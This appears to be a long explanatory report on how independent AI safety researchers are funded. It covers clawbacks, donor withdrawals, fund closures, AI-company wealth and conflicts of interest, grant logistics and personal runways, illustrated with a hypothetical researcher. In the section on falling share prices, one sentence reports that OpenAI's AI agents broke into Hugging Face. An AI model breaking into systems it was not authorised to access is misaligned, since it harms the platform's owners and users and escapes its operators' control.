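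On 10 November the fund's whole staff resigned. They said in a public letter that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the businesses behind the money, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Grantees who were still waiting for their money mostly had to look elsewhere, and those who had already received it risked having to return it. Under American law, the people winding up a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made in the two years before its bankruptcy if it was insolvent at the time. They can do this even if the recipient acted honestly, because the company got nothing of comparable value in return. If Ruth had received $80,000 in March 2022, she would have spent more than $50,000 of it by November,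 mostly on rent, food and taxes, but she could still have faced a claim for the full $80,000.

The FTX estate did pursue charities. In December 2023 Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other groups, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, which was everything the two had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They had other donors and could survive the loss, which an independent researcher might not. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, invited grantees who had lost FTX money to apply for replacement funding.

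Receiving several years of funding up front protects a researcher if the donor changes their mind. It offers much less protection if the donor turns out to be insolvent, because a larger payment means a larger possible claim for its return.

### Donors and grantmakers who leave

Donors can stop funding a subject even when they still have money. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced on the EA Forum that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. Grantees and forum users soon identified some of the abandoned subjects, including the moral status of digital minds and the welfare of wild animals. Moskovitz explained in the discussion that besides money, he and Tuna had limited attention and energy, and had to answer in public for whatever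 they funded.

Even 5% of a foundation's giving can be most of a small field's income. For a foundation that gives $700 million a year, that share is $35 million, and few other donors were interested in digital minds at the time. The researchers had not necessarily done anything wrong, but their funding had depended partly on how willing two people were to keep defending an unusual subject.

Other funders have since filled some of the gap. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its interests. Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds, although Manifund found no working web page for the fund in November 2026.

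Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's nonprofit, also lost Good Ventures' support. Two years later, Moskovitz became one of the first funders of Lightcone's own grant platform, and he may give it $10 million over its first year if things go well. Donors sometimes come back, but an organisation needs enough money to keep operating in the meantime.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 even though it still had about $3.7 million, because its managers no longer wanted to run it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing manager explains that other funders had started large programmes for the kinds of people the fund used to support, and that the managers had other work they thought would do more good. The manager also doubts that full-time grantmakers develop deep views about a subject, since they spend little time doing the work they fund.

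The last reason is the limits of the host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the manager had gradually begun to consider when assessing applications. Besides grants to individuals, the Centre had difficulty with grants to companies, because a charity must be able to show that the money served a charitable purpose, and with grants for work close to policy or advocacy, which charity law restricts. Some grants also risked harming the reputation of the Centre or of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good.

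The manager made the decisions, so their account is unusually good evidence of how a condition can affect research. The manager also considers the Centre's caution reasonable and says most of the fund's grants fell well within the rules, so the condition probably affected mainly unusual proposals.

When the fund closed, its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has new management. They forwarded applications to other funders where applicants had given permission. They retired the old name because they thought its reputation reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team had not yet earned that reputation.

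The Long-Term Future Fund could support almost any work on humanity's long-run prospects, but its narrower successor supports early-stage projects on powerful AI. The old fund already focused mostly on AI, so the change may redirect little money. It would matter to Ruth if she left AI out and studied only how institutions survive for two hundred years.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

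Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round could not have predicted its budget. The fund had planned to give $10–20 million through its Main track and expected to give $2–4 million through each of its Freedom and Fairness tracks. The final recommendations came to $63.13 million, of which Jaan Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz the rest. The Freedom track accounted for $31.22 million, at least seven times its expected budget.

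The round had more money but did not run smoothly. Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, wrote in September that the process had created "confusion and uncertainty", "backlash from some Evaluators" and "delays in grant decisions".

Part of the confusion was about the role of nine outside organisations the company had consulted on disputed proposals. It now says its earlier messages wrongly described them as able to approve or veto grants, when they could only give an opinion. The four it has named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. FAR AI was also one of the fund's recommended grantees in 2025. There is no evidence that any adviser abused its position, but in a field this small, organisations that know enough to judge a proposal may well be competing for the same money.

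The company also wants to avoid working with people who spread calls for violence, and to avoid backing projects likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Few people would object to the first restriction, since a grantee who called for attacks on data centres would endanger others and could discredit every project with the same donor.

The second part is harder to apply, because it depends on how an audience will react. A mathematician working on interpretability will probably never have to think about it, but someone who writes about whether AI companies should be allowed to exist may have to guess how angry an argument will make people and whether the company will blame the author for it. A private funder can decline the next application, whereas a university normally has to follow a procedure before it can discipline a tenured academic for something they have said.

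Even a published recommendation may not result in full payment. The fund announced its recommendations on 30 September 2026, and on 3 October it publicly withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. According to Manifund, the fund said it had learned after the announcement of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the remainder of the recommended grant.

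An applicant such as Ruth who resigned from a job or signed a lease on the day the fund published its recommendation would be relying on money that the funders could still withhold. Lightcone Commons gives its funders even more freedom, and advertises that they can join or leave at any time and commit nothing in advance. This makes it easier to attract donors, but applicants have no assurance that the money available this month will be there for a renewal next year.

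### Shares in AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Many other employees also plan to give. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that under a programme for early staff, the company gave $3 for every $1 in shares they donated. About half of employees take part in donation matching.

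Anthropic also plans to commit 5% of its shares to its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the valuation on listing, 5% is worth $75 billion. If the fund spent one-twentieth of that each year, it would give away $3.75 billion, about twice what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

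Very little of this may reach independent AI safety researchers. Anthropic mentions large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It says it does its own AI safety work inside the company. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, so a researcher who applied for money to study Anthropic would be asking the company to pay for its own critics. The fund's shares may not be used for lobbying or political giving, which limits one kind of influence but does not make the fund independent.

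OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the power to appoint the company's board and holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at OpenAI's October valuation. On paper, that gives the foundation more independence than a fund the company owns, but most of its wealth still depends on OpenAI's share price.

Suppose Ruth concludes that a treaty on AI can last only if it stops companies from training models above a certain size. Governments adopt the idea, and the price of Anthropic's shares falls by a fifth. A donor with $500 million in Anthropic shares would lose $100 million. If the donor had promised to give away 80% of the shares, only $20 million of that loss would be personal, and the donor's favourite charities would lose the other $80 million. The pledge therefore weakens the donor's selfish reason to dislike Ruth's research but adds a charitable one.

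Donors may also sincerely disagree with Ruth. Someone who spent five years building Claude probably believes that a careful company should stay at the front of AI development, and may still believe it after selling every share. Ruth might find it harder to get money from this donor than from one who made a fortune in shipping, even if neither had a financial interest in her conclusions.

Established donors have this problem too. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. Four of the main funders of AI safety research therefore had an early stake in one of the companies that safety researchers might criticise. Three of them had funded AI safety work before investing, which suggests that their interest in the subject did not come from owning the shares.

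### If the shares fall

Money from AI companies is also less secure than money from a mixed portfolio. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has now done so.

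Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which is funded by Coefficient and was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fortune behind Coefficient came mainly from Facebook, so the example illustrates a future risk better than the present situation. If employees of AI companies become the main donors, a fall in those companies' share prices could shrink the budgets of many watchdogs at once.

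In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. He also asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Both estimates are quick guesses.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion in AI shares, and gives away 8% of its assets each year. Its annual budget is $800 million. If the AI shares lose 80% of their value, the foundation's assets fall to $5.2 billion and its budget to $416 million. Diversifying before the fall would have protected most of the budget. A researcher with grants from three foundations would not be well protected if all three had invested in the same companies.

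Another of Chen's commenters suggests that a crash may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a fair point about work on systems that companies expect to build next year, since funding that rises and falls with AI companies arrives when AI is advancing quickly and such work is most urgent. It is less convincing for long-term research. Ruth's treaty has to last two hundred years, so a ten-year delay in AI would hardly change the value of knowing whether it could, and might even give governments time to use the answer.

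### How funders try to stay independent

Coefficient sometimes invests in companies as well as making grants. In October 2026 it explained that, by default, it and Good Ventures donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the foundation, Coefficient thinks it will have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027. If Coefficient funds a group that campaigns to regulate one of these companies, it has no financial reason to hope that the group fails.

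This removes a real conflict of interest for investments that Coefficient and Good Ventures make, but it doesn't cover Tuna and Moskovitz's personal holdings. The words "by default" also allow exceptions.

The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. According to Manifund, no single donor dominates it. Its restrictions exclude what may soon be the largest source of new money for AI safety, so it will probably stay smaller.

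Avoiding AI money altogether is difficult. In 2026 Astralis worked with Macroscopic, an early investor in Anthropic, on a $10 million request for proposals. Astralis can refuse a donation from an AI company's employee and still work with an organisation that has profited from AI shares. Whether that is a problem depends on who makes the decisions, and Astralis ran the request for proposals.

A third approach is to let someone else choose the grants. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. That was roughly a fifth of the fund, which exceeded £27 million. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million.

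OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process. It paid for more of the projects that had already passed expert review in the current round. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because reviewers had assessed the applications before OpenAI's money was announced. The institute would have decided which researchers received grants.

OpenAI could still influence later rounds by declining to contribute again. It also chose which fund to support. The Alignment Project covers subjects such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity, and a company that builds AI can welcome progress on all of them. Its funding of alignment research therefore does not show whether OpenAI would pay for research into its own conduct, or into a treaty that limited its products.

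### Has the money changed the research?

Documents show that funders and their hosts influence which work gets done. Good Ventures stopped funding work on certain subjects. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager adjusted grant decisions to suit a host charity, and Survival and Flourishing Corp refused to facilitate grants that evaluators had recommended. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a donor was protecting an AI company.

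Several prominent grantees openly criticise Anthropic. Academics, founders and campaigners signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* over the company's stock market listing. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build dangerous systems while exploiting a reputation for safety. The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution. MIRI has received money from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Resolution's $160 million grant is from Coefficient.

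Tallinn also gives critics some control over his money. Soares was an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, when Tallinn was the only funder, and is now one for Lightcone Commons. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, any of which could reduce an AI company's profits. There is little sign in these priorities that his investment in Anthropic has made him reluctant to fund restrictions on the industry.

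This evidence is strongest for famous people with secure organisations. Soares and Irving can expect other donors to take an interest if one withdraws. A junior researcher with a one-year grant has more to lose, and there is no record of the papers that people decided not to write. Most of the new donors from Anthropic also haven't had time to show how they respond to criticism.

Evidence from medicine is a reason to take seriously the possibility that donors influence research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 Cochrane review that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. Those companies were often paying for tests of their own products, so they were more closely connected to the research than an AI company employee who donates to a general AI safety fund. A comparable study of AI safety could compare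 how often researchers who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from AI-company donors later criticised the donor's company. It would need many more such grants than exist now.

### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Many critics worry more about how few people decide what the field works on than about shares in AI companies. Some supporters of the system describe that power in similar terms. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends grantmaking as a career partly because grantmakers can "shape strategy for the field as a whole". 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, depends mostly on grants, as do most of the organisations on its job board.

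A single call for proposals can be large enough to shape a field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work on a list of research areas that its staff had drawn up with advisers. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in the whole year. The call welcomed newcomers and covered requests from small sums for computing to money for new organisations, so researchers had a good deal of freedom within the list. But a researcher choosing between two equally interesting problems would have had an obvious reason to pick the one on the list.

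Other critics object to the beliefs that many of the donors share. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, regards Anthropic as essentially an effective altruist organisation and expects its listing to send billions of dollars to a movement Torres considers dangerous. The Trump White House has also criticised the movement, from a very different standpoint. Olson notes that the White House has singled out beliefs far from ordinary philanthropy, such as a strong interest in animal welfare.

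Torres's essay is a polemic, and its prediction about where the money will go has not yet been tested. Some evidence supports the narrower complaint that funding is concentrated among like-minded groups. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote after an earlier round that most of the money had gone to organisations explicitly associated with effective altruism. He thought the process was unusually virtuous by the movement's own standards, but accepted that people who reject those standards could reasonably find the result appalling.

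The usual reply is that funders disagree with one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built some disagreement into its process. In 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), it added separate groups of evaluators who judge the same applications by how well they serve freedom or fairness. This seems to matter, since the Freedom track ended up with about half the money in the 2026 round. But Tallinn and Moskovitz decided how much to entrust to each evaluator, so the variety lasts only as long as they want it.

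Funders are also growing in number. One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of the total, add the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. For the funders that Manifund lists, that number is about 1.8 for 2025 and about 3.0 for their expected giving in 2026.

That is a large improvement in one year, but much of it depends on AI-company wealth. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the score for 2026 falls to about 2.4. A second very large donor reduces Moskovitz's dominance, but a foundation that controls OpenAI may have conflicts of interest. For the next few years, it may be hard to reduce either problem without making the other worse.

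Funders are also less independent of each other than their number suggests. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Mowshowitz and Soares have evaluated applications for both. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund before he started Lightcone Commons, which was due to receive much of the old fund's remaining money. Lightcone waived its fees on that money to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closure announcement approved but said fees mattered much less than the likelihood that managers would favour friends and former colleagues.

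If the same few people advise several funds, a researcher they dislike can be rejected several times for the same reason. Lightcone Commons complains that funders in general "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", although it has an interest in saying so because it is advertising an alternative. Shared applications save researchers a lot of form-filling, but they may also spread one bad impression to more funders.

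New funders can still open up subjects that older ones have neglected. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic requested proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. They mentioned the role of neutral countries in verifying agreements, which is close to Ruth's treaty question. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application was supposed to take less than an hour. But Ruth would have had to notice the call before it closed on 23 October, and then explain how a treaty lasting two hundred years was relevant to middle powers in 2026.

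## What is it like to work alone on grants?

Suppose Ruth Calder misses the deadline for the middle powers call and asks BlueDot for $80,000 instead, so that she can leave mathematics and spend a year on her treaty question. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* require samples of recent work, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could help to prevent a catastrophe. The form is short, but the evidence takes much longer to build up because BlueDot wants signs that applicants have already started. Ruth would have to work on treaties unpaid in the evenings before she could get a grant.

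BlueDot decides in about two weeks, and may interview her or contact a reference first. Many other funders are slower. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a grant programme open to individuals, takes about three months after its deadline to decide and gives rejected applicants no individual feedback. *Lightcone Commons* announced a round every three months, with a deadline two months before each decision, so an applicant would wait two months for an answer if she just made the deadline and five if she just missed it. The money should arrive within another month.

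### Payment, tax and reports

BlueDot would pay Ruth directly. Coefficient also supports individuals, through partner organisations. In 2024 the median individual received the money 22 days after formal approval, compared with 50 days for American universities. When a regrantor wants to fund someone, Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission, then credits an online account from which the recipient can withdraw the money.

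If a funder can give only to charities, Ruth would need a fiscal sponsor, which may also do her bookkeeping, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). An independent researcher in France has said that self-employed people there have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan, and that working through a nonprofit could help because it could offer a real contract.

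Ruth has to sort out her own tax. BlueDot is British and treats the grant as a fellowship rather than a salary or a contract for services, so it does not send American recipients the forms that employers and clients use to report payments. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropologists, warns its American grantees that they may owe income tax even though they receive no form. A grantee in Brazil learned from a tax lawyer that the grant was exempt, while another in Australia found that Australia's exemption covered only full-time students.

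Suppose Ruth sets aside a quarter of the $80,000 for tax and spends $3,750 on an accountant and on travelling to meet other researchers. She usually spends $3,750 a month, including health insurance, so the remaining $56,250 lasts fifteen months, if BlueDot lets her spread the grant over that long. Her next funder may need six months to decide and pay, so she has to apply by the end of month nine.

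BlueDot would expect a brief weekly update on what she had produced and how her thinking had changed, regular conversations about whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and a short report at the end. She could not take another job, even part-time. If she found a full-time post during the grant, she would have to return any unspent money.

BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* are much smaller and involve less contact, but recipients need written approval for any material change and must send a report within 60 days of finishing. Coefficient commonly asks grantees for an update every six months. It does not normally require written reports, but the law typically requires it or its partners to collect them from individuals.

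When a renewable Coefficient grant nears its end, staff investigate again, much as they did the first time but with more attention to progress. Ruth's BlueDot grant is for changing careers, so she would probably need a different funder for her second year, and that funder would have to learn about her work from the beginning.

### Two people who tried it

In November 2021 John Wentworth, a 29-year-old alignment researcher working alone on grants, published a guide for people who wanted to do the same. He expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he typically got a decision in about a month. He chose his own research problems, in alignment and the theory of what makes something an agent, and posted most of his work on the online forum LessWrong.

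Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before he got his first grant about a year later. He never went to graduate school, although he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a doctoral programme. He knew some of the people who made decisions at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given him several grants.

His guide tells newcomers to work out the most important problems in the field and how they would solve them, then publish their reasoning with plenty of examples. He guessed that a large majority of people who could do this clearly would get money.

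Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes his failed attempt to work alone on AI alignment. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He began in April 2016 and supported himself with part-time work for much of the next two and a half years. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, which he says sounds like a lot to a student but not much to a software developer. As a freelancer, he also had to pay his own social insurance, do his own accounts and save for periods without a grant.

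When the money from Christiano ran out, Möhn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund. Both rejected him, and in March 2020 he announced that he was going back to software.

Möhn thought his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not built relationships with people who could vouch for him. He did not blame anyone else. He rarely met other alignment researchers and did not want to move, for family reasons. A training camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself from March to May.

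The two accounts largely agree about what grantmakers wanted. Wentworth could show them a strategy they understood, and some of them knew him. Möhn was still learning machine learning, for the third time by his own count, while trying to produce results that would get him hired. Neither account is much help in estimating the odds of success, because people who succeed are more likely to write guides, and few people who fail write about it as frankly as Möhn.

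A third researcher took less risk by keeping a full-time job and writing about alignment in the evenings for about a year. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down this person's application too, but it reached other funders, and one offered a grant a few months later, so there was no gap in income.

Since Wentworth wrote his guide, the Long-Term Future Fund has closed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has withdrawn its recommendation of a grant to him. In 2021 he wrote that his main funder complained of having too few good projects. This year's grantmaking.ai round funded only about one application in eighteen.

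But there are more places to apply now. Someone in Möhn's position could ask BlueDot for a few thousand dollars to attend the camp and would probably get an answer within a week. BlueDot also funds the kind of long, full-time study that Möhn later wished he had done first. More study might have made him a researcher, but he suspected that he was better suited to software development than to theory.

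### Supervision, company and security

Research without a supervisor is slow. After several months of working alone, one independent researcher in London wrote that it was hard to know whether to stick with an idea or try another, because each one took so long to test and nobody more experienced was there to comment. Another researcher, at a research organisation, doubted that juniors working alone would ever become senior researchers, and couldn't think of another field that expected them to.

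Wentworth sees an advantage in working alone. He thinks alignment researchers have not yet found the right way to frame their problems, and that someone who is not committed to a senior researcher's approach is more likely to find a new one. This argument is stronger for people with his technical background than for beginners, and stronger for conceptual work than for experiments, where an experienced colleague can often see what has gone wrong.

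Beginners without a permanent employer can get some supervision through mentoring programmes. The best-known is MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with established researchers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers.

People who work alone also miss having colleagues. One grantee wanted colleagues to share the routine coding for experiments and point out mistakes. Some funders now provide a place to work. Foresight's programme combines grants of $10,000 to $100,000 with office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin, according to Granted AI. BlueDot's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco in early 2027, with flights, housing and food paid for. Ruth could probably manage eight weeks away. Möhn wanted to stay in Kagoshima, so he organised a remote writing group for alignment researchers instead.

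Job insecurity is harder to fix. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a fictionalised list of applications it had only just accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. Another independent researcher thought the first year or two of funding was quite easy to get, but saw no plan for afterwards other than a job at one of the big labs. A mediocre doctorate also comes with a title, so it can look better on a CV than a few years of unsuccessful independent research.

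Longer grants would help, and a few are available. BlueDot's maximum grant of $200,000 would support Ruth for two and a half years at $80,000 a year, although BlueDot intends the money for a career change. Coefficient makes grants lasting several years, but it usually takes four to six months to investigate one. Someone with enough money for three months would need another source of funding while waiting for the answer.

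Some people who live on grants would rather have a job. The independent researcher in London had nearly been hired by local research organisations. Soon after FTX collapsed, the researcher who doubted that juniors could develop alone argued that training programmes were producing more of them than organisations could hire, and that independent research had become the default for the rest. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it similarly said that the field had plenty of courses, fellowships and study grants for developing people, but much less support for starting organisations that could employ them.

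Experienced professionals face this difficulty too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career transition they had made.

Small grants sometimes help start organisations that later hire people. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* uses this example to raise money, so it is unlikely to be typical. It does show how a field could create more jobs for people who have outgrown beginners' grants, though people who took those jobs would work under a manager again.

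### What became of the grantees

Few funders have published systematic evidence about what individual grantees went on to do. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up 23 grants worth about $804,000 at least two years after the fund had made them. Some of the grants funded projects other than research, including a YouTube channel about alignment and a community centre in Moscow.

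| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The top two rows make up 48% of the grants and about 41% of the money. Sempere puts the success rate a little lower, at 30–40%. If all six grants with little information had gone well, 74% of the grants would have been successful.

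That is a real possibility, because Sempere relied mainly on quick online searches. When he followed up on some of the missing grantees, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A professor who publishes little still has a department and colleagues who know about their work, but a funder deciding whether to renew an independent researcher's grant may search online and find nothing.

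Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A funder acting on this finding would ask for a track record, as BlueDot does, so more people would have to work unpaid before their first grant. His sample covers less than 3% of the 820 or more grants the fund made before it closed.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025. Of the 106 people in its breakdown by cohort, about 46% said they had received funding since the programme, and most worked for AI safety organisations. MATS treats these figures as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey does not show how many people were living on that funding.

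Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes four people who received its grants to prepare for careers in fields such as AI safety. One joined the UK government's AI Security Institute, another the biosecurity group SecureBio, and a third Epoch AI and then MIRI. The fourth began a doctorate at Cambridge while working for a research programme in Africa. Coefficient chose these stories to advertise the grants, and none is about someone who stayed independent. Funders of career grants seem to see working alone as a step towards a job.

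Bryce Cai, who joined SecureBio, estimated that without his grant he would have moved into AI safety several months later. For someone who would have found a job anyway, a grant may do no more than bring the move forward by a few months. Ruth has no such job to move into, so she could work on the treaty full-time only with a grant.

### Does the next application change the research?

Möhn changed subject several times while trying to get hired or funded. In 2017 he began implementing a planning algorithm, hoping a nonprofit would hire him. The next year he applied to another nonprofit, which did not hire him, but he improved its software anyway. He later wrote that he should have stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch each time. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him, over machine learning, which seemed most relevant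 to alignment.

No funder told Möhn to study machine learning, and he might have chosen it even with a private income, because he wanted to be useful. But the need to impress the next employer or funder clearly affected how long he stayed with a problem. Rejections can have a similar effect. When the Long-Term Future Fund turned down the researcher who wrote in the evenings, it explained what the application lacked, and the researcher started working on what was missing.

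Short grants also favour work that produces something quickly. In *Cosmos Grants Are Back*, a call aimed mostly at individuals, the Cosmos Institute expects a major deliverable within 90 days. Even a year is short for many projects. In the MATS survey, about 36% of people from the two most recent cohorts had published anything since the programme, compared with about 75% of those from earlier ones. Part of the gap is probably due to the time it takes to finish a paper, though the cohorts may differ in other ways. A researcher who has to reapply in month nine will often have only drafts to show.

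There is less evidence that funders push individuals towards particular opinions. In its call for work on AI governance, Coefficient Giving said that familiarity with its general perspective would probably help an applicant, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Wentworth thought in 2021 that grantmakers cared more about whether research could plausibly prove useful than whether they agreed with it.

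Wentworth's reasoning depended on money being plentiful. He had compared notes with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated applications and held very different views. They expected to rank applications differently but to agree on most of those good enough to fund, because there was enough money to back ideas they each thought were probably wrong. A funder that can support only one application in eighteen has to choose among the good ones, and the evaluator's opinion about which problems matter most can then decide which applications get funded.

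Funders have tried to let grantees change their plans. BlueDot expects plans to change and asks only that the grantee produce something valuable even if the original path fails. Cai had planned to spend his Coefficient grant on introductory projects in several areas of AI safety. When SecureBio offered him an internship, he dropped that plan with Coefficient's support. The change was easy to approve because it led towards a job in a field that Coefficient funds. A grantee who wanted to switch from chip inspection to studying medieval treaties might have to argue harder.

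The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from anyone at any time, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to ask for. This openness should help researchers choose a first problem, but it helps less when their second application has to report that the first year produced no answer.

Wentworth advised one applicant to write up the research process even more carefully than the results, and the same advice might help Ruth. In month nine she could show a funder which old treaties she had read, which of her models had failed and what she now thought an inspector would need to know. Some funders would accept that as a year well spent. If she expects her funder to want a finished paper, she will probably put the two-hundred-year question aside around month six and write about something smaller.

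## What can a researcher do with personal wealth?

Ruth Calder would have less reason to swap her two-hundred-year question for a smaller one in month six if she were living on her own money. She might have enough capital to live on the returns indefinitely, or enough savings to last a few years. She could also work part-time or ask her readers to pay. Many people combine these sources.

### How much money it takes

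A common rule of thumb for living on investments is to withdraw 4% of the portfolio in the first year and then raise that amount with inflation. It comes from the American financial planner William Bengen, who looked in 1994 at American market returns since 1926. He found that a retired person with a mix of shares and bonds who followed this rule would not have run out of money within 30 years. At 4%, an income of $40,000 a year requires $1 million. An income of $90,000, about what John Wentworth expected to make in 2021, requires $2.25 million.

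Ruth is 34 and might need the money for fifty years, so 3% would be more cautious. That raises the two sums to $1.33 million and $3 million.

Someone with less capital has to spend it down. If a researcher has savings *S*, spends *W* at the end of each year and earns a return *r* above inflation, the money lasts

*n* = −ln(1 − *rS*/*W*) / ln(1 + *r*) years.

If *W* is no more than *rS*, the returns cover the spending and the money never runs out. The table ignores tax.

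| Yearly spending | Capital for a permanent income at 4% | At 3% | How long $200,000 lasts with no return | With a 2% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $500,000 | $667,000 | 10 years | 11.3 years |
| $40,000 | $1 million | $1.33 million | 5 years | 5.3 years |
| $45,000 (Ruth) | $1.13 million | $1.5 million | 4.4 years | 4.7 years |
| $90,000 | $2.25 million | $3 million | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |

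Investment returns add only a few months to a runway this short. Spending matters much more, since a researcher who can live on $40,000 a year instead of $90,000 can make the same savings last more than twice as long.

A permanent income would free Ruth from the pressure to renew her funding, while savings would only postpone it. With $200,000 she could work for 53 months, but if her next funder needs six months to decide and pay, she would have to apply by month 47. In the year before that, she would have the same reason as any grantee to produce something a committee will like. She would still have had about three years without that pressure, which she thinks she needs for the treaty question.

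### Part-time work

Suppose Ruth teaches or programs two days a week and earns $25,000 a year after tax. Her savings then have to cover only $20,000 a year, so $200,000 lasts ten years. She has three days a week for research, which over ten years adds up to six years of full-time work, compared with 4.4 years if she had no job.

However, those six years of work take ten years to do. That pace might suit a question about the next two centuries, but it would be a poor choice for someone who expects dangerous AI systems by 2028 and wants to help prevent the damage. This arithmetic also leaves out the work lost to switching between a job and a hard problem.

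An employer in an unrelated business has little interest in what Ruth studies at weekends. If she worked part-time for an AI company, her contract might require her to get permission for outside publications or give the company rights to what she invents. She would also know that she could lose her job for publishing a paper criticising the company.

### Income from readers

Andy Matuschak designs software and other tools meant to help people think. He doesn't work on AI safety, but he has written in detail about living as an independent researcher. In *Three years of crowdfunded research* (2023), he says his main income is a membership programme, which he first saw as a way to pay his bills "without contorting myself through grant applications". He writes that he answers to hundreds of strangers on the internet rather than to a few grant committees, as most researchers do.

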